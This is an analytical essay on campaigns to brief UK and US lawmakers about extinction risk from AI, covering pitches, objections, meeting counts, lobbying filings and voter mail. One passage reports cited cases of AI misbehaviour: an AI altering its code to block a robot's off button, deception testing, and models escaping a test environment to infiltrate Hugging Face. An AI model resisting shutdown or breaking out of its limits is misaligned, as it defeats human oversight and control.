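The two countries differ most in who attends. Parliamentarians themselves attended 126 of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez counted. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, and reached only two members of Congress, both through their aides. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so few are free to screen advocates. A member of the US House may employ 18 permanent staff, whose work includes deciding what deserves the member's time.

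García Martínez recommends trying out new arguments on staff, because they ask more questions and are frank about what they don't understand. This advice works poorly in Congress, where an aide may be the only person the advocate ever meets.

Her results may also make the method look more effective than it would be in Congress. Only 42% of the people in those 140 briefings were MPs, and 35% sat in the House of Lords. Lords never face an election, so they can support a strange-sounding cause without worrying what voters will think, unlike members of the US House of Representatives, who are up for election every two years.

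### The half hour

British briefings last about 45 minutes and American ones about 30. Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single meeting could take up all of that time.

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* published by Torres (2026), which draws on material from ControlAI and PauseAI, allots two minutes to thanks and introductions, five to who is worried, seven to how AI works and why nobody can guarantee its safety, eight to solutions, and eight to questions and the request. It also warns volunteers not to dominate the conversation, although this timetable has them talking for most of the meeting. Orpheus instead gave a short introduction, then paused so that the aide could steer the rest with questions.

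The discussion of who is worried comes early because it gives lawmakers a reason to keep listening. García Martínez found that if she simply said AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it, and a lawmaker had no reason to trust her on the subject. So she showed them the CAIS statement and its signatories, and explained who Hinton and Bengio were. Lawmakers would read down the page, and some remarked on finding Bill Gates there. This is an argument from authority, and a fair one to use with people who have no time to read research, but the advocate still has to explain why the authorities are worried.

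ControlAI relies on the line "AI is grown, not built", meaning that nobody can tell how a trained model works by inspecting it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has guessed that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how these models work. The next point is that companies are building agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, faster than they are learning to control them. García Martínez avoids terms such as "AGI" and keeps the points few, because a lawmaker who takes a public position will have to defend it in their own words. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same from meeting to meeting and experiments with the rest.

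She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove them safe before the public uses them. She brings press cuttings, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and polls. In a YouGov survey for ControlAI, 87% of Britons supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. American volunteers can cite a Gallup finding that 97% of Americans think AI needs rules, though this is less useful than it looks because it would include someone who only wants a rule against deepfakes.

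Advocates use examples of AI misbehaving to make the risk more concrete. García Martínez showed lawmakers a 2024 study by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a handout for congressional offices, describes an experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research in which an AI running a robot changed its own code to stop a person from using the off button. Palisade's founder, Jeffrey Ladish, came to think there was plenty of research on such behaviour but too few people explaining it. He has since appeared in a widely watched video with Sanders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CAIP gave live demonstrations at its events, and one congressional aide responded, "that's terrifying".

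An aide might object that researchers designed these experiments to provoke bad behaviour. Advocates have had a stronger answer to that since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share code.

### Objections and the answers to them

If someone says the risk sounds like science fiction, the *Meeting Cheat Sheet* suggests replying that the people building the technology are the ones giving the warning, and that nuclear fission went from a laboratory discovery to Hiroshima in under seven years. Orpheus met less disbelief than expected. Some aides were already worried about something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and were glad that somebody was working on the problem.

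It is harder to explain how AI would kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggests that AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a pathogen takes so many delicate steps in the right order that the attempt would probably fail. Advocates can say that their argument doesn't depend on any one method, but that makes it hard to test. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes this complaint, saying that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove.

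Volunteers learn to respond to the objection that experts disagree by saying that they disagree only about how large the risk is, and that even the lowest estimate is 10%. This is false. Many computer scientists think the warnings are overblown, and an aide who knows any of them will stop trusting the volunteer.

**The companies are hyping their products.** García Martínez thinks this is a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This answers the charge of greed well, though people who sincerely believe in the risk could still be wrong about it.

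One objection is that jobs and other present harms matter more. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The volunteers answer that companies expect AI to match humans within two or three years, after which it will affect every other problem, and that treaties take years to negotiate.

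Conversations also drift towards jobs because jobs are easier to talk about. A senator once asked Sam Altman whether he had jobs in mind when he called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence. Altman talked about employment and didn't correct him. ControlAI cites the exchange as an example of experts softening their warnings in front of politicians.

One objection to regulating AI is that China will win. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September 2026 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Advocates answer that no country wins if anyone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, and that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They propose treaties that take effect only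 when enough countries have joined.

That should satisfy someone who believes that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but someone who doesn't will see only an advantage the United States would be giving up. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because satellite images show how many missile silos a country has but not what software its data centres are running. The volunteers' proposal depends on tracking AI chips instead.

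Some people object that regulation will stifle innovation. The usual answer is that people trust medicines and aeroplanes because governments regulate them. This works well for groups that want testing or audits, but less well for ControlAI, because drug regulators eventually approve most of the drugs that pass their tests, while ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence at all.

Some objections come from beliefs that lawmakers don't state until an advocate asks. One British parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm. Volunteers reply instead that OpenAI's board tried to slow the company down and lost within days. The gentle question is safer, because when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, it accused him of lacking candour, not of moving too fast.

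### The request and the next meeting

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, García Martínez has mentioned possible next steps earlier in her briefings.

In Britain she sought support for a campaign statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems.

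When ControlAI showed the text to MPs and their staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them. But over 100 parliamentarians had supported the text by February 2026, and she concluded that advocates should want a lot of evidence before they weaken a message that matters to them.

She was right about the word, but the statement is milder than this suggests. Supporters have to agree that experts have warned about extinction and that superintelligence would threaten security. Its only policy is one the British government had already promised, and it does not mention a ban. American lawmakers have no such promise to hold their government to, so supporting an equivalent statement would require more of them.

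Congressional aides tend to want draft legislation. Many asked Orpheus for it, but Orpheus had a policy paper of more than 20 pages and wished for a short bill and a one-page summary instead. One reader of Orpheus's account commented that offices get annoyed when someone brings them a new problem and expects them to think of the solution. CAIP's model bill and ControlAI's draft both meet this need.

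Volunteers make a wider range of requests. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* lists three: a classified briefing on AI from the intelligence agencies along with one from ControlAI, a ban on superintelligence using the government's existing national security powers, and an international treaty. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), PauseAI volunteers who visited Congress that year wanted a treaty with China to halt frontier AI, a public statement about extinction, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill on testing advanced models. A legislative assistant can't deliver a treaty with China but can arrange a briefing, and agreeing to one gives the volunteer a reason to come back.

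Advocates learn little from how friendly a meeting was, since aides are polite to everyone. One sceptic who had worked in Washington told Orpheus that offices hire many aides for their skill at pretending to listen. Orpheus sent everyone the finished policy paper and wrote personally to the most interested. Some aides gave better evidence of interest by sending questions or drafts of their own work, or by introducing Orpheus to colleagues. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or taking a leading part in someone else's. Orpheus found about four aides who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation, and thought finding them was probably the main benefit of the trip.

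### A sales funnel for lawmakers

ControlAI runs these meetings as a process that it tracks with numbers. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), the version of the donor appeal on ControlAI's website, compares this process to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people see an advertisement, how many enquire and how many buy. Nobody can work directly on an international ban, so ControlAI picks the most ambitious step toward one that it can both act on and count.

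The first step is a meeting, and the second is public support for the campaign statement. ControlAI later added a third step, a public declaration. A lawmaker counts as having made one only if they explicitly mention extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence, in speech or in writing, after ControlAI has briefed them in person. By April 2026, 21 British lawmakers had done so.

Staff can then work on the step where the most people drop out. About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 supported the statement. At that rate, 30 more supporters would take about 90 more meetings. If a better pitch raised the rate to one in two, the figure ControlAI gave a year later, 60 meetings would be enough.

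ControlAI gives its junior staff the job of raising these numbers. It argues that other AI safety groups depend on talented people having successes they can't repeat, such as a bestselling book. It also says that staff with a clear number to raise can't fool themselves about their progress.

These counts can mislead a little. Someone with a target for signatures will be tempted to seek the easiest ones, perhaps in the House of Lords, where a signature counts the same as a minister's. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, and a declaration made after a briefing may have had some other cause. The funnel is a good way to manage a small team, but it doesn't measure how much 21 declarations contribute to getting a treaty.

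In Congress, a member who supports a bill can take the further step of cosponsoring it, which puts their name on the public record next to a specific text. Cosponsoring is stronger evidence of support than endorsing a general statement.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Most other groups in Washington open with an easier subject. At the Center for AI Policy's panel for House staff in January 2024, experts were mainly concerned that an AI designed to answer innocent questions might also be able to build new weapons, according to the center's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024). Orpheus listed loss of control among other dangers. Groups that focus on national security talk about cyberattacks and bioweapons, which members already fear and have committees for.

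The best evidence for a narrower message concerns the public. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest and persuasion, published a trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, uses the trial to argue that campaigners should start with harms that are close to people's lives and that people feel able to fight.

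The same essay concedes that ControlAI's small team persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a lawmaker in a briefing hears a specific request from an advocate, while someone reading about extinction at home has nothing obvious to do about it. The trial therefore raises more doubt about ControlAI's advertising than about its briefings.

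CAIP's experience suggests that the size of the request matters more than the words used to describe the risk. Green-Lowe spoke openly about catastrophe and kept getting meetings, but he said that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research with aides tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He guessed that a unilateral moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. He wrote this in 2025. By September 2026, Sanders and Casar had proposed a ban, so at least some offices had become more receptive.

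That month, a warning about extinction from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, jolted lawmakers. But the bill with the best prospects was narrower. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz were discussing a text about nuclear and biological threats that AI might make possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who thought it the only viable option before 2027. Cyberattacks had also drawn attention in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (IAPP, 2026).

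ControlAI would say that a member who has heard only about bioweapons will be satisfied with a law about bioweapons. That is probably true, and such a law might not cover a system that escapes human control by itself. García Martínez thinks that an advocate who changes the message to please someone loses their trust once they find out, which they will, because congressional aides talk to each other. Orpheus later regretted saying so little about loss of control, and came to favour more emphasis on sudden leaps in AI's abilities and on AI that automates AI research.

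Supporters of the blunt approach can also cite experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. So talk of extinction doesn't seem to distract people the way critics such as Lennard fear. It may still distract Congress, because a committee has a limited number of hearings.

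Advocates who expect to see the same aides for years should probably tell them about the risk of extinction at the start, and can still make a modest request.

### Is ignorance the main obstacle?

ControlAI believes that the main thing preventing a ban is that people don't know about the danger, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to persuade someone. Congressional offices did have a lot to learn about AI. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised when CAIP told them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, CAIP met a representative who did not know that people can't simply inspect a language model to see how it works. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre was.

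Congress's AI knowledge gap had not closed by 2026. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, as saying that politics is short of technical talent, especially on the right. After Coxon's resignation, the policy adviser Sam Silverman told the Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from an actual researcher for the first time. Lawmakers also hold some false beliefs that a briefing can correct. *The current bottleneck is political will* identifies the assumption that the people building AI must know how to make it safe, when the companies have never claimed to have solved that problem for superintelligence.

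But the theory doesn't easily explain the aides who met Orpheus in 2023. Many of them understood the danger and seemed genuinely concerned, but had no plans to do anything about it. They were glad that somebody else was thinking about it. An aide with many priorities can accept that AI might kill everyone and still work on something else, such as the farm bill.

By September 2026, the warnings were hard to miss in Washington. A reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States didn't win at AI, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Speaker Johnson advised lawmakers not to panic. Congressional leaders in both parties talked about AI constantly that month but could not agree on what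 to do.

ControlAI could reply, as its plan says, that having heard a claim is different from understanding it, and that a president acts only when voters, colleagues and the press all push for the same thing. But then any failure can count as a sign that awareness hasn't spread far enough. The premise that lawmakers lack awareness was a good guide in 2025, when most offices had heard nothing, but it is a worse one now that the lawmakers who matter most have heard the warning and either don't believe it or care more about China.

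### Whether the warning could backfire

One objection to ControlAI's appeal for money is that governments might respond to its warning by racing for a weapon. There is some precedent for this. Researchers connected to the AI safety movement founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, a Greek report based on the Washington Post.

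ControlAI also replied that superintelligence would probably kill its makers instead of giving them power, so even a leader who cares only about power has a reason not to build it.

ControlAI's critic answered that leaders will always be tempted by AI short of that point, because each rival can use it to gain on the others even when all of them know the risk. The critic therefore wanted a mass movement strong enough to overrule those leaders. ControlAI also wants public pressure, but it expects most leaders to agree once they understand the risk. Another participant pointed out that politics has done fairly well at limiting nuclear weapons, and someone replied that it had also been very effective at creating them.

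Sanger and Volz reported that more than 1,300 computer scientists deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt when they called for a slowdown in 2026. The letter is an odd model for people who want to prevent a race, because it warned in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb and helped to start the American programme that built one first.

Trump and Johnson both responded as the critic would have predicted. They accepted that AI is powerful and ignored the claim that nobody could control it. But they did not need ControlAI to tell them that AI is powerful, because the companies say so every week and the race with China was well under way before the briefings in Congress began. The danger of giving governments that idea was much greater ten years ago. An advocate in 2026 can do little to make AI sound more useful to a government, but may still persuade some officials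 that they could not control it.

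## How many meetings there have been, and what the counts measure

By April 2026 ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. It has also published totals of over 100, 200, 300 and 400. These may all be accurate, because they are counts of different things: members, offices, members and staff together, meetings, or lawmakers in several countries.

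### ControlAI's figures

The earliest total comes from ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which covers every country where the group works and lists the United States among its plans for expansion. The April figures come from the appeal to donors, and the later ones from the group's website.

| Date | Figure | What ControlAI counted | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over 200 | Parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year | All countries |
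| April 2026 | 18 | Members met in person over five months | US |
| April 2026 | Over 90 | Congressional offices briefed over the same five months | US |
| April 2026 | Over 300 | Meetings with lawmakers | All countries |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Members and staff briefed since mid-2025 | US |
| August 2026 | Over 400 | Lawmakers briefed since November 2024 | US, UK, Canada and Germany |

Eighteen members is about 3% of Congress, and 90 offices is about 17%. ControlAI did not make clear whether the 90 included the offices of the 18 members. If the 90 did not include them, the group had reached at least 108 offices, or about a fifth of Congress. Some of the offices may have been committee offices, which would lower the share.

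The June figure of "over 100 members and staff" may not show growth since April. Eighteen members plus one aide from each of 90 offices makes 108 people, so the figure could describe the same meetings that ControlAI reported in April. On the same web page, ControlAI also describes the figure as "100+ briefings", which counts briefings rather than people. The two counts can differ because one aide may attend several briefings and several aides may attend the same one.

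The August total is the least useful for judging the American campaign. ControlAI describes it as more than 400 lawmakers, "including the UK Prime Minister's office", so it was using "lawmakers" loosely. Congress accounted for less than 5% of the total if the American part was still only the 18 members, but more than a fifth if ControlAI counted each of the 90 offices as a lawmaker.

ControlAI's Canadian work shows how much repeat visits can raise a count of meetings. One employee, who writes under the name Ishual, has run it alone since his first meeting in July 2025. By late November 2026 he had given over 200 briefings and had briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers for at least half an hour each, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). If each briefing was for one lawmaker, about a third of them were return visits. The count of 135 is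 therefore a better measure of how many lawmakers have heard the argument. ControlAI gives no minimum length for the briefings in its American figures.

People outside ControlAI get the numbers wrong too. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* follows the volunteers' cheat sheet in calling García Martínez's 140 British meetings "congressional briefings". ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress when Torres posted this in April 2026, so a volunteer who took the phrase literally would have overstated the number almost eightfold. The mistake is easy to make because ControlAI calls all these people "lawmakers", but repeating it to an aide is risky, since the aide can ask colleagues whether they've heard of the group.

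### Other groups' counts

Other groups have published much less. Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional aides in two months of 2023, or 25 to 35 a month, while ControlAI's advocate reached about 18 offices a month. But Orpheus counted meetings, some of which may have been with the same office, and the novelty of ChatGPT made meetings unusually easy to get at the time.

Orpheus met only two members of Congress in those two months, while ControlAI's advocate met between three and four a month. That is the more impressive part of ControlAI's record, because members are much harder to meet than their staff.

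The Center for AI Policy may have held more meetings than either of them if, as Green-Lowe said, its staff saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress once a quarter. If every member's office had one such person, "most" would mean at least 268 meetings a quarter, or roughly 90 a month. That seems high for a team of ten with two lobbyists, but it's possible if other staff also took meetings. Many of those meetings would have been with aides who already knew the group, so they would have been easier to get than ControlAI's first meetings.

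### Could 18 advocates meet all of Congress?

The April figures allow a rough check of ControlAI's estimate that 18 advocates could meet every member within three to six months.

One advocate met 18 members in five months, or 3.6 a month. At that rate, 18 advocates would meet about 65 members a month and need a little over eight months to meet all 535. They could reach offices much faster. If each reached 18 offices a month, together they would reach 324 a month and all 535 in under two months. ControlAI's figure of three to six months falls between the two results.

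ControlAI said it held the 18 meetings in five months with "~1 staff member" on Congress, but a second had joined in the last month, so the work took closer to six months of one person's time. The starting date is also uncertain. Five months before April is about November 2025, but the campaign began that summer. At the end of the appeal, ControlAI gives 18 as the number of members it has met in the United States, without mentioning the five months. It may therefore have met no members before November, in which case a fairer rate would spread the 18 over about nine months.

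| Basis for the rate | Members per advocate per month | Months for 18 advocates to meet 535 members |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate, five months | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Including the second advocate's month | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| One advocate, nine months | 2.0 | 14.9 |
| ControlAI's work in Canada | About 8 | 3.7 |

Each advocate would have to meet about five members a month to finish in six months, or about ten a month to finish in three. Ishual's average in Canada falls within that range, so the estimate is sound if members of Congress are as easy to meet as Canadian parliamentarians. They will probably be harder to meet, because competition for their attention is fiercer. ControlAI also told donors that it didn't know how much time its advocates would spend with staff instead of members.

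Miotti expects new advocates to do at least as well as the first ones did at the same stage, and gave several reasons in a reply to a reader of the appeal. The group can teach its method, and its early staff had no insider networks and at most a few years of experience in policy. A new employee starts with a tested pitch. Each lawmaker who supports the campaign makes the next one slightly easier to persuade, even in another country, and the American advocates could point to dozens of British supporters from their first day. He thought the main risk in growing was the ordinary one of hiring and training people badly.

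These are good reasons to expect better briefings, but weaker reasons to expect each advocate to keep meeting new members at the same rate, because the first people to accept a meeting are usually the most willing. Canada provides some evidence of this, where Ishual had briefed 89 lawmakers by April 2026 and about 46 more by late November. Even if the first 89 took the full nine months from July 2025, his rate fell from about ten new lawmakers a month to about six. He wasn't necessarily doing worse, since he was also gathering signatures for a statement that over 40 parliamentarians now support. But advocates in Washington would have follow-up work too, and 18 of them would be competing to meet the same 535 members.

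The calculation also assumes that every member eventually agrees to a meeting. Some will refuse however many advocates ControlAI hires, so the realistic target is to meet with every office rather than every member.

A running total of members briefed also doesn't fall when those members lose their seats. Dozens of members will be new in January 2027, after an election that gave Democrats at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some aides will also lose their jobs or move to other offices, taking what they learned with them. ControlAI's next report would be more informative if it gave the number of sitting members it had briefed.

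### What the disclosure filings confirm

According to lobbying disclosure filings, ControlAI's American arm, Control AI US, Inc., registered as its own lobbyist with effect from 1 July 2025, which is consistent with the group's claim to have started in the middle of that year. A registration for an outside lobbyist took effect on 19 March 2026. That was too late to explain much of the April figures, but hired professionals may have contributed to ControlAI's later American results, alongside its own junior staff.

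ControlAI's earlier federal lobbying filings concerned three bills on deepfakes and listed two lobbyists who had once worked in Congress, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI*. A total of all its federal lobbying therefore includes some work unrelated to extinction.

Other groups' filings can be just as misleading about their motives. The Center for AI Policy was open about extinction, but the bill listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* is Senator Brian Schatz's AI Labeling Act of 2023. A group can sincerely support a small bill as a step toward a larger one, but someone searching the database for "extinction" would miss that lobbying.

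The sums that groups report are small. Sunny Gandhi of Encode reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses for the second quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). The AI Policy Network reported $130,000 across four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Longterm Wiki gives a 2025 total of about $420,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, with $310,000 spent in-house and $110,000 through an outside firm, Michael Best. The site's automated check could not verify these figures, so they still need to be confirmed.

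The Action Fund's total may also count some money twice, which would make it too high. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists has to include what it pays outside firms in its reported expenses, and each firm separately reports the same money as income. If the Action Fund followed this rule, the $110,000 is already part of the $310,000. The AI Policy Network's total may have the same problem if it combines the group's own reports with those of a firm it hired.

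Spending is also difficult to compare between groups, because they round it to the nearest $10,000 and can choose between definitions of lobbying. Encode used the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which leaves out appeals to the public. A group that uses one of the tax definitions may have to include those appeals and its lobbying of state governments, so it can report more spending for the same work in Congress.

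Even with these problems, the groups are clearly a tiny part of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, but 90% of the lobbyists qualified by mentioning AI itself.

### The filing that names superintelligence

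On 20 April 2026 Jeffrey H. Starr signed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that describes one of its subjects as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The filer was almost certainly the AI Policy Network, though a reader might naturally guess ControlAI.

The filer's address is a suite at 8 The Green in Dover, Delaware. Skyline Capitol, a Washington lobbying firm, gave the same address for the AI Policy Network when it registered the group as a client, according to the U.S. Senate. Many companies use that building as a formal address, so the shared address alone would prove little. But the report also lists Clay White, Skyline's contact person, among its lobbyists, and the phrase about uncontrolled superintelligence matches the one that Legis1, a lobbying tracker, attributes to Skyline's work for the AI Policy Network in 2025.

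Skyline's own address is in Washington, so it probably did not file this report. The AI Policy Network appears to have filed it as both registrant (the organisation doing the lobbying) and client (the organisation it lobbies for), as groups that lobby on their own behalf normally do.

The report lists six lobbyists, all with experience in Congress. Chris Stewart was a Republican congressman from 2013 to 2023, and White was his chief of staff. Ethan Saxon was deputy chief of staff to the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, and Carrie Adams worked for Senator John Fetterman and Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The team can therefore approach both parties through former colleagues, whereas ControlAI's first advocates had no such contacts.

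The AI Policy Network names 14 bills, and none of their titles mentions a ban on superintelligence. Seven appear under trade, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, and five under science, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The group also lobbied for federal funding for research on AI alignment and control, and for a law to make the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent. A congressional office could have discussed any of these with the group without hearing much about superintelligence.

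The phrase is weak evidence of how often the subject came up. It appears in three of the report's four sections, each time in the same standard sentence, which also mentions the "opportunities" of advanced AI. Starr signed another report containing the phrase in July 2026. A search of the database for the phrase would return more results over time even if the AI Policy Network never raised the subject in a meeting.

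### Why the filings don't list meetings

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires groups to report their spending, the issues and bills they lobbied on, the names of their lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It does not require them to name the members or aides they met, or to give the dates or number of meetings. In the April report, the AI Policy Network's entry under contacts is "U.S. Senate, U.S. House of Representatives", which would be the same however many meetings it had held.

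Other countries collect different information. In Canada, lobbyists have to report their arranged meetings with members of Parliament and senators every month, with names and dates, so anyone could check ControlAI's claim to donors that its Canadian employee had held more meetings with representatives in February 2026 than any other lobbyist or advocate. Germany asks for the number of staff who work on lobbying. ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag lobby register lists zero staff and zero spending for 2025, but the group did not register there until January 2026.

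Nobody outside ControlAI can check its counts of 18 members and 90 offices in the same way. Only a few members of Congress publish their calendars, and there is even less public record of aides' meetings. The figures are believable because they are modest and ControlAI volunteered that it had met far fewer members than offices. The group could make them easier to check by listing the members it has met, but some of those members might then be less willing to meet it again. It could avoid that problem by instead publishing quarterly totals for members, offices, meetings and first meetings.

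## Messages from voters, advertising and public events

Congressional offices can more easily ignore a briefing when no voter has raised the subject, so ControlAI pays for advertisements and videos, collects the email addresses of people who respond, and prompts them to write to Congress. Other groups train volunteers to visit congressional offices. FLI has spent more effort on an alliance of unions, churches, progressives and Trump supporters, many of whom care more about children and jobs than about extinction.

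### From an advertisement to a congressional inbox

To use ControlAI's online tools, voters first enter their address. *Mail your Congress Members*, for example, then generates a letter to the voter's representatives, which ControlAI prints and posts. Users can also join a mailing list, so the group can ask them to write again.

By April 2026 the list had about 180,000 subscribers, and 30,000 people had sent lawmakers over 200,000 messages about superintelligence. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) put the number of messages at 160,000 in January. Both message totals include Britain, though most of the messages went to American lawmakers. The number of people is a better measure than the number of messages, because each American can write to two senators and a representative. If ControlAI counts a letter to all three as three messages, the average sender has used the tools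 only about twice.

When ControlAI emails the list to ask for messages, about 2% of subscribers respond. It hopes a $50 million annual budget would increase the list to 2 million people within a year. The table shows how many people would then respond to each appeal, in total and on average per House district (there are 435).

| Mailing list | Response | People who write | Per House district |
|---|---|---|---|
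| 180,000 (April 2026) | 2% | 3,600 | 8 |
| About 135,000 (Americans only) | 2% | 2,700 | 6 |
| 2 million (ControlAI's hope) | 2% | 40,000 | 92 |
| 2 million | 0.2% | 4,000 | 9 |

The second row uses an estimate from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that a quarter of subscribers are British. The last row is there because ControlAI considers it safe to assume that the response rate won't fall tenfold as the list grows. If it did, 2 million subscribers would send only slightly more letters than 180,000 do now. The rate will probably fall somewhat, since people who sign up after seeing the same advertisement thirty times are probably less committed than the early supporters.

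ControlAI suggests concentrating on a few states, perhaps swing states, so that election campaigns there notice the issue. The seven swing states of 2024 have 79 House districts. If all 2 million subscribers lived in those states and 2% of them wrote to their members of Congress, each representative would receive about 500 letters and each senator about 5,700. However, reaching 2 million subscribers there would require roughly one in 25 adults to subscribe.

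The plan's advertising budget is $16 million. That would buy about 1.8 billion views at $9 per thousand, which Miotti and colleagues take as the average price on YouTube. Prices vary a lot, so the number could be anywhere from 700 million to 5.3 billion. ControlAI assumes that 60% of its advertising money goes to the United States. If that applies to the $16 million, Americans would see the advertisements about 1.1 billion times, or four times per adult. ControlAI thinks people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, so it would probably aim at only 5% or 10% of adults.

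Getting to 2 million subscribers this way looks slightly optimistic. ControlAI's material has had about 200 million American views so far, including free ones, and has gained one subscriber for every 1,100 views. At that rate, another 1.8 billion views would bring in 1.6 million subscribers at $10 each. If 2% of them wrote to Congress after the first appeal, each person who wrote would have cost ControlAI $500. Later appeals cost almost nothing, so after ten appeals the cost would fall to $50 per response. The plan therefore depends on people staying subscribed and continuing to write.

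### What offices do with the mail

A congressional office usually checks that the writer of a message lives in the member's district or state, and may ignore anyone who doesn't. A junior aide or an intern then logs the subject and the writer's position in a database. Staff group identical messages and send all the writers the same reply. The member may see only a weekly count and a few letters that an aide found interesting.

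A form message adds one to that count. A personal letter can do more, because it may contain a reason or a local fact that the member can repeat, and it shows the writer cared enough to spend half an hour on it. Ninety-two form messages would probably get an aide's attention if they arrived in one day, but an office that serves about 760,000 people might not notice them if they were spread over a year.

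The count may also hide differences in what people want. A voter who asks for a global ban on superintelligence and one who wants labels on deepfakes could both be counted as "supports AI regulation". This is a bigger problem for ControlAI than for groups that would be content with testing or audits.

Other groups' tools are meant to make messages less uniform. Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* drafts a message that the sender can edit, and passes on any reply. PauseAI US has a similar email tool and a phone tool, which volunteers learn to use at its *Grassroots action workshop*. The phone tool calls the volunteer, suggests a script and connects them in turn to the Washington offices of their representative and two senators. Calls are harder to process in bulk than emails because somebody has to answer them.

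Congressional staff now use chatbots to manage mail from voters, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*. The rules let a chatbot draft a reply if staff don't tell it who the voter is, though most of the aides interviewed didn't know the rules. Someone who uses a website to warn Congress about superintelligence may therefore get a reply written by a chatbot.

Offices sometimes respond to voters. In an experiment described in *Talking to Congress*, contact from constituents made Michigan state legislators 12% more likely to support a bill. But form emails seem to have done little for ControlAI in Britain. Its subscribers sent more than 10,000, which gained the group an estimated five to ten of its parliamentary supporters, or at most one per thousand emails. By contrast, about half of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed in person went on to support it.

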